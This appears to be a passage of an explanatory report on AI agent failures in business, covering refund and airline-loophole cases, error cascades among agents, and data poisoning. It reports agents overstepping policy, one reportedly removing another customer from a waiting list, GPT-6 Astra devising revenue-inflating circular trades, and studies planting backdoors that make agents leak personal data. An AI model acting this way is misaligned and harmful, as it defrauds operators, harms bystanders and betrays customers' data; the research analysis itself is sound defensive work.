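Claudius's customers had to keep asking. In a case that IBM described to CNBC, an agent apparently became more generous because of its own success. Future Humanism's *Silent Failure at Scale* (2026), a blog post, retells the story. A customer talked a customer-service agent into a refund that company policy didn't allow, then left a good public review. The agent's training had taught it to value good reviews, and it began granting more refunds outside the policy to get more of them. The loop runs like this:

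improper refund → good review → higher score → more improper refunds

Suppose customers leave a good review after 40% of refunds and 5% of polite refusals. If the agent's first refund earns a good review, its record shows a 100% success rate for refunds. Further refunds bring that estimate down towards 40%, but this is still eight times the rate for refusals, so more experience won't make the agent stop. The agent has correctly learned what earns good reviews, but its score leaves out the cost of refunds. If the average refund is $50, refunds are worthwhile for the operator only if a good review is worth at least $50/(0.40 − 0.05), or about $143.

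A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations while in use, so the reviews must have influenced the agent's later decisions in some other way. The agent might have kept notes on what worked, or the company might have retrained it on conversations that ended in good reviews. Future Humanism doesn't explain which, and it doesn't give the company's name, the date, the number of refunds or the amount lost. IBM sells software for supervising AI, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. The mechanism is plausible, but the public evidence that it happened is anecdotal.

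If it did happen, the failure was silent because each refund would have looked like a normal transaction. Future Humanism recommends watching approval rates over time. If an agent normally approves about 100 of 1,000 refund requests a week, a week with 130 approvals would stand out, even if a reviewer saw nothing odd in any single refund.

### The ticket that could not be changed

Unlike the refund agent, which broke its operator's policy, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed every rule in an airline's policy and still found a way to give a customer what the policy seemed to forbid. It did this in τ²-bench (Barres and Dong, 2025), a simulated test of customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies in which another program plays the customer. To pass an airline task, an agent must tell the customer everything essential and leave the booking database in the correct state (*Reinforcing Real-world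 Service Agents*, 2026).

In one task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights, so the test expects a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's reasoning, which relied on a rule allowing "all reservations, including basic economy" to change cabin. The model could upgrade the ticket to ordinary economy for a fee, which would remove the ban, and then change the flights. The test marked this as a failure.

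Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate, but added that in other contexts such a path around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a rule or goal in a way its author didn't intend. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic described a second route, cancelling the ticket and booking a new one, and said that sympathy for customers in difficulty appeared to drive this behaviour.

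There is a good case that the model gave good service. The policy allowed both steps, the customer paid extra, and the airline kept a passenger who might otherwise have asked for a refund or complained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his post *Claude Opus 4.5* that a human representative who knew of the option ought to offer it, and said that staff had done so for him. He thinks the airline should fix the rule if it dislikes the result.

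The case against starts with why airlines sell inflexible tickets at all. A low fare attracts people who care mostly about price, while those who may need to change their plans pay more. Suppose basic economy costs $200, ordinary economy costs $260, and one passenger in ten needs to change flights. If the upgrade always costs $60, the average passenger pays:

| Strategy | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
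| Buy ordinary economy at the start | $260 |
| Buy basic economy and upgrade only if plans change | $206 |
| Do the same, then downgrade and get the $60 back | $200 |

Nobody who knew about the second strategy would choose the first, so the airline would lose $54 on each passenger who switched. The third strategy is possible because the model's plan could include a downgrade after the change. It costs the airline little if a human representative occasionally offers the upgrade, but an agent that offers it to everyone could leave passengers with almost no reason to buy the more expensive ticket. If 100,000 passengers switched from ordinary economy, the airline would lose $5.4 million. It could reduce this loss by charging more for late upgrades.

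When Mowshowitz put the question to Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, all three favoured refusing the customer, while Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping. An experiment by Anthropic is a better guide to where the fault lay. When its researchers changed the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any route to a modification, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the fault lay mainly in the original policy, which didn't state the airline's intention, although the airline would still have borne the loss.

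The airline could have closed the upgrade loophole with one sentence stating that a ticket sold as basic economy keeps that fare's restrictions even if the passenger later changes cabin. The original rule depended only on the current cabin, so an upgrade removed the restriction. A booking system could enforce the new rule without relying on the model's judgement. Cancelling and rebooking needs a separate rule, such as charging the current fare for the new ticket and refunding only what the old ticket's terms allow.

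Finding such gaps in advance is harder than closing them. If an agent can take 10 kinds of action, an operator can check each one by hand, but those actions can be combined into 1,110 sequences of one to three steps. A capable agent searches those sequences each time a customer wants something the rules don't directly allow.

TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, an August 2026 column, relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about a user called Andrew. He reportedly asked an AI agent to book a gym class, and the agent tampered with the waiting list to move him up and removed someone ahead of him. If the story is accurate, the agent went much further than Opus 4.5 did, because another customer lost a place. The account is second-hand, so it is hard to know exactly what the agent did.

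### Succeeding every time

An operator needs an agent to apply its policy correctly for every customer, so an average score can mislead. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k, the same arithmetic as for the steps of a long task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 43% chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts.

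pass^k also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is again 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58%. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%.

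Published scores often leave this out. Anthropic averaged its results for Opus 4.5 over five trials. On the older airline test, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 56% in a single run, according to the leaderboard in Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*. Those models date from early 2025, so their scores are no guide to agents in late 2026, but they illustrate why a single run can't establish consistency. With a score of 56%, pass^4 would be about 10% if every task had a 56% chance of success, but 56% if the models always passed the same 56% of tasks and always failed the rest.

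The measure also depends on which answers the test counts as correct. If Opus 4.5 finds the upgrade route every time, it scores zero on that task for any k, even though it treats every customer the same way.

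## Chains of agents: how errors pass from one to the next

Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to restrain Claudius, but it approved most of the lenient treatment that Claudius proposed. Operators can also build much longer chains, in which one agent might read a supplier's invoice, another match it to an order, a third schedule the payment and a fourth record it in the ledger. A cascade occurs when one agent's error spreads to others that accept its output as correct. Each extra agent may catch the error or repeat it, and experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results about which happens more often.

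### One false claim in six networks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement in small groups of agents and tracked how many agents adopted it. They treat each group as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from agent j to agent i if i reads j's output. An agent has adopted the error if its output states the false claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

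The spread depends on two probabilities. β is the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error between rounds. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error at round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j that i reads. At β = 0.3, an agent that reads one affected colleague has a 30% chance of adopting the error. If it reads three, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

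While few agents hold the error, this equation is nearly linear, and the error grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

Here A is a table of which agents read which, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If five agents all read each other, ρ(A) is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a manager, it is 2. The ratio βρ(A)/δ works much like the reproduction number R. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for the fully connected group of five, so βρ(A) is 1.48, well above δ, and the error grows easily.

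The criterion fails for a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, as is often the case in invoice processing. A graph with no loops has a spectral radius of 0, so the criterion predicts no growth whenever δ is above zero. Yet when Xie and colleagues tested a chain of five agents with δ at 0.005, the tracer reached 92% of agents. The spectral radius describes growth that can continue indefinitely. In a chain, growth stops at the last agent, but by then nearly every agent may be wrong. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic and don't claim that it is a calibrated measure of risk.

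These estimates of β also come from a very artificial task. The tracer was a random codeword unrelated to the agents' work, so the trials measured how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false claim.

In a second experiment, researchers put a plausible error, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested six popular frameworks for connecting agents, with three or four agents in each. Every agent adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Giving an agent the job of reviewer or quality checker did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

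In groups with a manager, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 16% of agents in the CrewAI framework and 10% in LangGraph. A correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. Xie and colleagues interpret this increase as growing resistance to correction, but the count would rise in any group that kept working, so it is better evidence that delay leaves more work to clean up.

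### Authority

A bare false claim usually failed when the researchers inserted it as an ordinary message, without putting it in an agent's instructions. In nearly every setting it corrupted the final result in 12% of tasks or fewer, although one framework reached 47% on logic and calculation problems. The picture changed once the same kind of claim came with a phrase such as "per company policy", or posed as an urgent security fix:

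| How the false claim arrived | Final results corrupted, five frameworks | Final results corrupted, CrewAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As company policy | 85–100% | 32–52% |
| As a security emergency | 77–100% | 33–47% |

The agents seem to have responded more to a claim's apparent authority than to its content. That would also explain why the outdated notice spread so well, since it was in an agent's instructions. In a finance department, a wrong figure can have the same authority because it comes from the ledger, even when there is no attacker.

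CrewAI and LangGraph both use a manager, but LangGraph was corrupted in nearly every task that used a persuasive framing, so the shape of a network can't fully explain the result. The way the software routes messages and the manager's instructions for handling them must matter too.

### Blocking an error

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. It caps the number of rewrites, a protection the ledger agent lacked. The fastest setting forwards claims that aren't in the record with a warning, and the strictest looks them all up.

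Averaged over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the error, the results were:

| Defence | Final results free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tracing claims, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Tracing claims, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Tracing claims, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
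| Screening whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Restricting which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two methods kept most final results clean largely by preventing the group from finishing its work, so an operator who counted only errors would have thought the methods fairly good.

In LangGraph, when the error was presented as company policy, the fastest setting kept only 58% of results clean, well below the 89% figure. The researchers had also built a knowledge base for the checker, so many of the relevant facts were already established. A company whose ledger is wrong would be tracing claims back to a bad source.

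Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the ability to hold back or return a claim, only 3% of results were clean, compared with 2% with no defence. This fits the earlier finding that agents often report a number even after being warned that it failed a consistency check.

### Measuring each agent separately

Xie and colleagues use the same β for every agent in a network, although some agents may be more careful than others. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each agent individually. Its method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), runs each task twice under the same conditions, with an error planted in one of the runs. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed. It scores factual errors, invented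 content, departures from the source and irrelevance separately.

REPA then fits two sets of numbers for each agent. The first measures how changes in earlier agents' outputs alter the agent's input, and the second measures how changes in its input alter its output. With a single type of error, the second set is one number, m. An agent with m = 0.5 halves the change it receives, and one with m = 1.2 enlarges it by a fifth.

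The values of m multiply along a chain, so three agents with m = 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5 pass on 72% of the original change. If an error reaches the last agent by several routes, REPA adds the contributions, so two routes that each pass on 40% add up to 80%. With four types of error, m becomes a four-by-four table, because one type can cause another. For example, an invented fact in the input can also make the output less relevant.

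The test covered three of Alibaba's open Qwen models and six ways of organising agents, including voting, debate and a simple sequence. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final response without following the error from agent to agent. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent should receive documents retrieved from an outside source. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and token use was 16% higher.

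A good ranking helps an operator decide which agent to check first, but it doesn't forecast losses. REPA predicts how much an answer will change, which Yu and colleagues note is different from the probability that the task fails. The questions were about subjects such as photosynthesis, blockchain and the Roman Empire. Moving a decimal point on an invoice barely changes the text but can change the payment tenfold, so for billing the comparison would need to score amounts of money directly.

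### When a second agent corrects the first

Longer chains can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on ten subjects with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, a drop of 36%. Across all chains, each handover lowered the score by an average of 0.072.

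Factual accuracy, however, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both measures can fall if later agents delete or soften specific claims, some of which were true. This might do little harm to an essay, but an invoice that loses a correct line because an agent couldn't find support for it is wrong by the value of that line. The score also depends partly on how closely a claim resembles a reference fact. That is a poor test for amounts of money, because a sentence with the figure $4,200 can be almost identical to one with $42,000. Jamshidi and colleagues add a language model's judgement to the score, which may catch some of these cases.

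Errors most likely shrank here, rather than spreading as they did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, because the models' training had included some information about the subjects. If one model writes something false about a scientific topic, the next can compare it with what it learned in training. But training can't show whether a particular company moved its data last week. Billing agents mostly handle private facts like this, such as contract prices and bank details, and a second agent can correct errors in them only if it has another record to consult.

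A group of agents can make the wrong choice even when its members hold the facts needed to make the right one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have decided the vote for the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

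Telling agents to trust one another more would not be a safe solution, because it would help a group listen to its one well-informed member but would also help a member that lies. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually identify the liar. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic's researchers argue that trust has to depend on the source, as when a court discounts the word of a witness with something to gain.

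### Who is supposed to check?

Agents can have the right information and still leave the checking to somebody else. Such failures were already known in 2025, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways groups of agents fail, drawn from more than 1,600 records. Xie and colleagues summarise its three categories as flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were common causes. MAST gave later researchers shared terms for these failures, but its records predate the models that companies now use.

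*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with safety guidelines. Ten of the tasks were from consultancy and two were from software. The teams were better at achieving the goal but followed the guidelines less closely. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes another will deal with a problem.

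Adding a second checker can make errors more likely to slip through. If one agent is solely responsible for checking invoices and checks 90% of them, 10% go unchecked. If two agents share the job and each independently checks only half because it relies on the other, 25% go unchecked. Each would have to check about 68% of invoices to match the single agent, and even more if both use the same model and tend to skip the same invoices.

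Anthropic's researchers observed that such agents can behave alike. In an early version of one software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent repeated requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. None of the agents had passed on a false claim, but each responded to the shortage by asking more often, and together they made it worse.

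### The bullwhip effect

Supply chains have a similar, well-known failure called the bullwhip effect, in which small swings in what customers buy turn into large swings in what factories make. Students have long reproduced it in the Beer Game, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order from the next. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which builds a similar test for companies run by language models, notes that human players reliably produce the effect.

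Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, showed that it can arise even if nobody panics or miscalculates. Take a shop that forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods and aims to hold enough stock for a lead time of L periods. Each period it replaces what it has just sold and adjusts its target to the new forecast. The latest demand enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the order is

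(1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier.

If demand in one period is independent of demand in the others, the variance of orders is the variance of demand multiplied by (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which equals

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock will vary its orders more. With L = 2 and p = 5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12. The wholesaler treats the shop's orders as its own demand and multiplies the variance again. After four stages the multiplier is 2.12⁴, or about 20, so the factory's orders have about 4.5 times the standard deviation of customer demand.

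Suppose customers normally buy 100 cases a week but one week buy 110. The shop orders 114. The next three stages order about 120, 127 and 138, and several weeks later they cut their orders below normal when the unusual week drops out of their averages.

The number of periods in the average makes an enormous difference:

| Periods averaged (L = 2) | Variance multiplier per stage | Over four stages |
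| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 28,561 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 2.2 |

An agent that reacts only to the latest figure is therefore dangerous in a supply chain, even if its arithmetic is always correct. Averaging over a longer period reduces the danger but slows the agent's response when demand really has changed.

Sharing information also helps. If all four stages can see what customers buy and forecast from that, Chen and colleagues' bound on the variance uses the total lead time of 8 periods once instead of multiplying the effects of four separate stages. The bound is then 9.3, less than half the figure without sharing. The delays still cause some swings.

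Experiments with language models have had similar results. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that short-sighted, self-interested agents worsened the inefficiencies of a simulated supply chain they managed, and that sharing information reduced the problem. In *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, Happily.ai describes a Beer Game in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave each station's decisions to a separate agent. Over 32 weeks, the agents' costs were 2.6 times those of human teams, and the factory's worst order was ten times real demand.

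Happily.ai's agents worked without feedback from one another, so the result may reflect that setup as much as the model's ability. Agents with better instructions and shared data can beat human teams on average, but their costs can vary a lot between runs of the same game. An operator who sees one good run therefore still knows little about how high costs could go.

### Bankruptcy and bad choices

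Losses can also change what agents do next. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied this in three linked experiments in *Claude Coke*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the first, agents ran businesses in a simulated supply chain, and ordinary coordination failures put many of them out of business. The second tested which tools agents chose when they needed to recover losses. Financial pressure could change which tools they chose and how often they used them, and the available options for recovering losses were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web.

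The third experiment used a simulated checkout to measure how readily web-browsing agents would complete a transaction when the page gave little sign of the illicit business behind it. An agent that would refuse to take part in a crime may see only a form, a price and a payment button. Checking each click for harmful content would find little, because the harm lies in what the purchase is for.

Hollbeck and colleagues first used the models available when they submitted the paper, then repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer ones. Two of the newer models were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse. The experiments show a plausible path from a stock-ordering problem to misconduct, but the researchers designed each part of that path and made the harmful tools available. The experiments don't measure how often a struggling business agent would find such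 tools by itself.

Pressure can also lead agents into more familiar kinds of misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the auditor KPMG AZSA, six agents ran the firms in a simulated coffee market over 90 days. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much more money than the other models. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra also devised circular trades to inflate revenue or net income. In the simplest such trade, one firm sells beans to another for $10,000 and buys them back for the same price. Each firm reports an extra $10,000 of revenue, although neither has gained anything.

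A circular trade needs a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to be one. This was better protection than a second approval from the same model, because Sonnet had different training and was responsible for its own accounts. But such protection depends on which agent is on the other side of the deal.

### From experiments to live billing

The ledger loop, the DN42 scan and Lobstar Wilde's transfer each involved a single agent, so they offer no direct evidence about cascades. Most of the experiments begin with an error planted by a researcher, so they can measure how far an error travels but not how often errors start. An operator needs to know both, because a network that spreads nearly every error may still be cheap to run if errors are very rare, and one that stops 94% of them may be expensive if it handles a million invoices.

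The groups were also small, usually three to six agents, and they exchanged prose, whereas billing systems pass many figures as database fields. An ordinary program always accepts the price it reads from such a field, which amounts to a β of 1. Replacing that program with an agent that sometimes questions a strange price could reduce the spread of errors. The experiments compared agents with other agents, so they don't show how often this would happen.

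Finance departments have checks that most of the experimental groups lacked. Before paying an invoice, many companies match it against the purchase order and the record of delivery. This gives the checker separate evidence, which agents seem to need to correct errors in private facts. The protection weakens if agents produce all three documents from one another's output. Double-entry bookkeeping exposes only entries whose two sides don't balance, so it would miss a $500 bill that an agent recorded as $5,000 on both sides.

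The bullwhip effect applies most directly to agents that order stock, because the formula depends on delays and forecasts and holds whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model follows the ordering rule. Payments also involve delays, so an agent that overlooks a pending transfer could pay the same supplier twice, just as Beer Game players often order again because they overlook goods already on their way.

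An operator can measure some of this by planting 100 invoices with known errors in a test copy of its system, disconnected from the bank, and counting how many each agent accepts. Even if an agent rejects all 100, its true acceptance rate for errors of that kind could be as high as about 3%. The test would also have to include errors backed by the company's own records.

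## Poisoned training data and poisoned memory

Planting known errors in a test copy of a billing system measures how an agent handles bad input, but it won't reveal a fault that someone has hidden in the agent itself if the fault appears only in circumstances the test left out. Data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves, can create such a fault. Memory poisoning instead plants false or biased content in the notes or documents that an agent consults after training. Data poisoning is still mostly studied in laboratories, but ordinary companies have already tried a mild form of memory poisoning on the public.

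### How outsiders reach training data

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly copied from the public web, so anyone who publishes online may contribute to it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, which for an agent may include records of other agents doing similar work. Outsiders can't influence these examples as easily, but developers sometimes get them from contractors, data suppliers or public collections, and the people who provide them could be dishonest or careless.

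Most of what people post never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages, simulating the posts to avoid polluting real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for junk, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages. The chance that a poisoned comment on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

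0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection, although most of those pages would have no comment section. Advertisements didn't work at all, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

The chance that poisoning works also depends on the kind of text planted. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. A company that wants future models to praise its products may therefore be more likely to succeed than someone who plants gibberish to damage them.

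### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A billing agent with a backdoor might handle every invoice correctly except those containing a certain phrase, which it approves without checking. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model like this can pass the usual functional tests.

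Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one invoice in a million. A test on 10,000 invoices has about a 1% chance of including it, and an operator would need to test nearly 700,000 for a 50% chance. The attacker can also choose a phrase that never appears by chance. A backdoor may therefore be much harder to find by testing than a common-mode error, which checking a single invoice can expose.

Developers can record where a model and its data came from, and sign the files so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but this helps only a little against poisoning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, notes that such records don't establish that a model behaves safely. A file that was already poisoned when the developer signed it will still have a valid signature.

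### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of training data that an attacker controls, and a well-known 2024 experiment used 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be much harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

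The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, except for some smaller models, which got half or double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

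The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poison 0.00016% of the total. The table compares this with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1%:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
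| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600.

The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 is like guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

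The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, probably in part because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the association the model has learned. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. It also held for fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

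However, gibberish is very simple to teach. A model that produces nonsense in response to a trigger phrase might hold up a payment queue, but it wouldn't redirect a payment. The models were also small, and the team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

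### What later work found

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the study's result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could make an agent do something more harmful: run a command chosen by the attacker when its input contained a trigger. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other material, it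 did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Even that lower rate is far too high for an agent that can make payments, because an attacker can try again.

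The poison in that experiment also came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. About as much poison as had reliably produced gibberish almost never produced a harmful command, so 250 documents isn't a general threshold.

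It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a commercial bias. They pretrained models on text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing or Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

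Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

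Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let a be the weight that the model gives to the task of continuing lists and b the weight it gives to the name Michael. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the model learns only that

a + b = 1.

The model tends to attribute the trait to the task, so nothing unusual happens when someone asks it an ordinary question. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the trait, which adds a second equation, a = 0. The model then has to attribute the trait to the name, so b = 1.

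The effect has limits. One Gemma model learned the German backdoor without clean data when the training set was large enough, and unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect by itself. But the effect also appeared in an image classifier, where adding correctly labelled digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. A company that buys training data might test a supplier's batch by training a small model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the batch to its own clean records.

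### Poisoned records of agents at work

Companies that want a cheaper agent often have a powerful one perform many tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model on records of its work. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian research institutions poisoned such records. One test used the retail part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, in which an agent changes orders and handles returns. The poisoned records gave the agent a backdoor that made it send a customer's personal details to an outside server and then carry on with the customer's request.

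They started with about 4,000 clean records and varied the number of poisoned ones:

| Poisoned records | Relative to clean records | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

Increasing the number of poisoned records from 80 to 100 took the attack from almost never working to almost always working. A filter that removed half of the poisoned records would therefore have stopped an attacker who planted 100, but not one who planted 250.

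The filters, four models designed to flag dangerous content, did much worse than that. The most sensitive, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged 7.8% of the poisoned retail records and 51.8% of the clean ones, because it reacted to the addresses and card details that are common in normal retail conversations. The other three caught less than 5%. Another defence, which looks for unusual activity inside the model, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks.

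An attacker may not need access to the training records. In another version of the experiment, the researchers hid instructions in a tool or web page that the powerful agent used while producing those records. When the agent followed the instructions, the record of it doing so became training data for the smaller models. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models followed the same hidden instructions in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterwards, they did so in 100% and 92%, respectively.

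One filter, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the poisoned web records in this version without flagging any clean ones, which would have left about 370 of 1,242. In the researchers' other web tests, 225 poisoned records had barely any effect and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell how well it would have worked after filtering.

The poisoned retail agent's success rate on normal tasks rose from 23% to 44% because most of its training data was good, so an operator would have had reason to be pleased with it. In a related test, further reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks raised normal performance from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the task succeeded, and the agent could leak data and still succeed.

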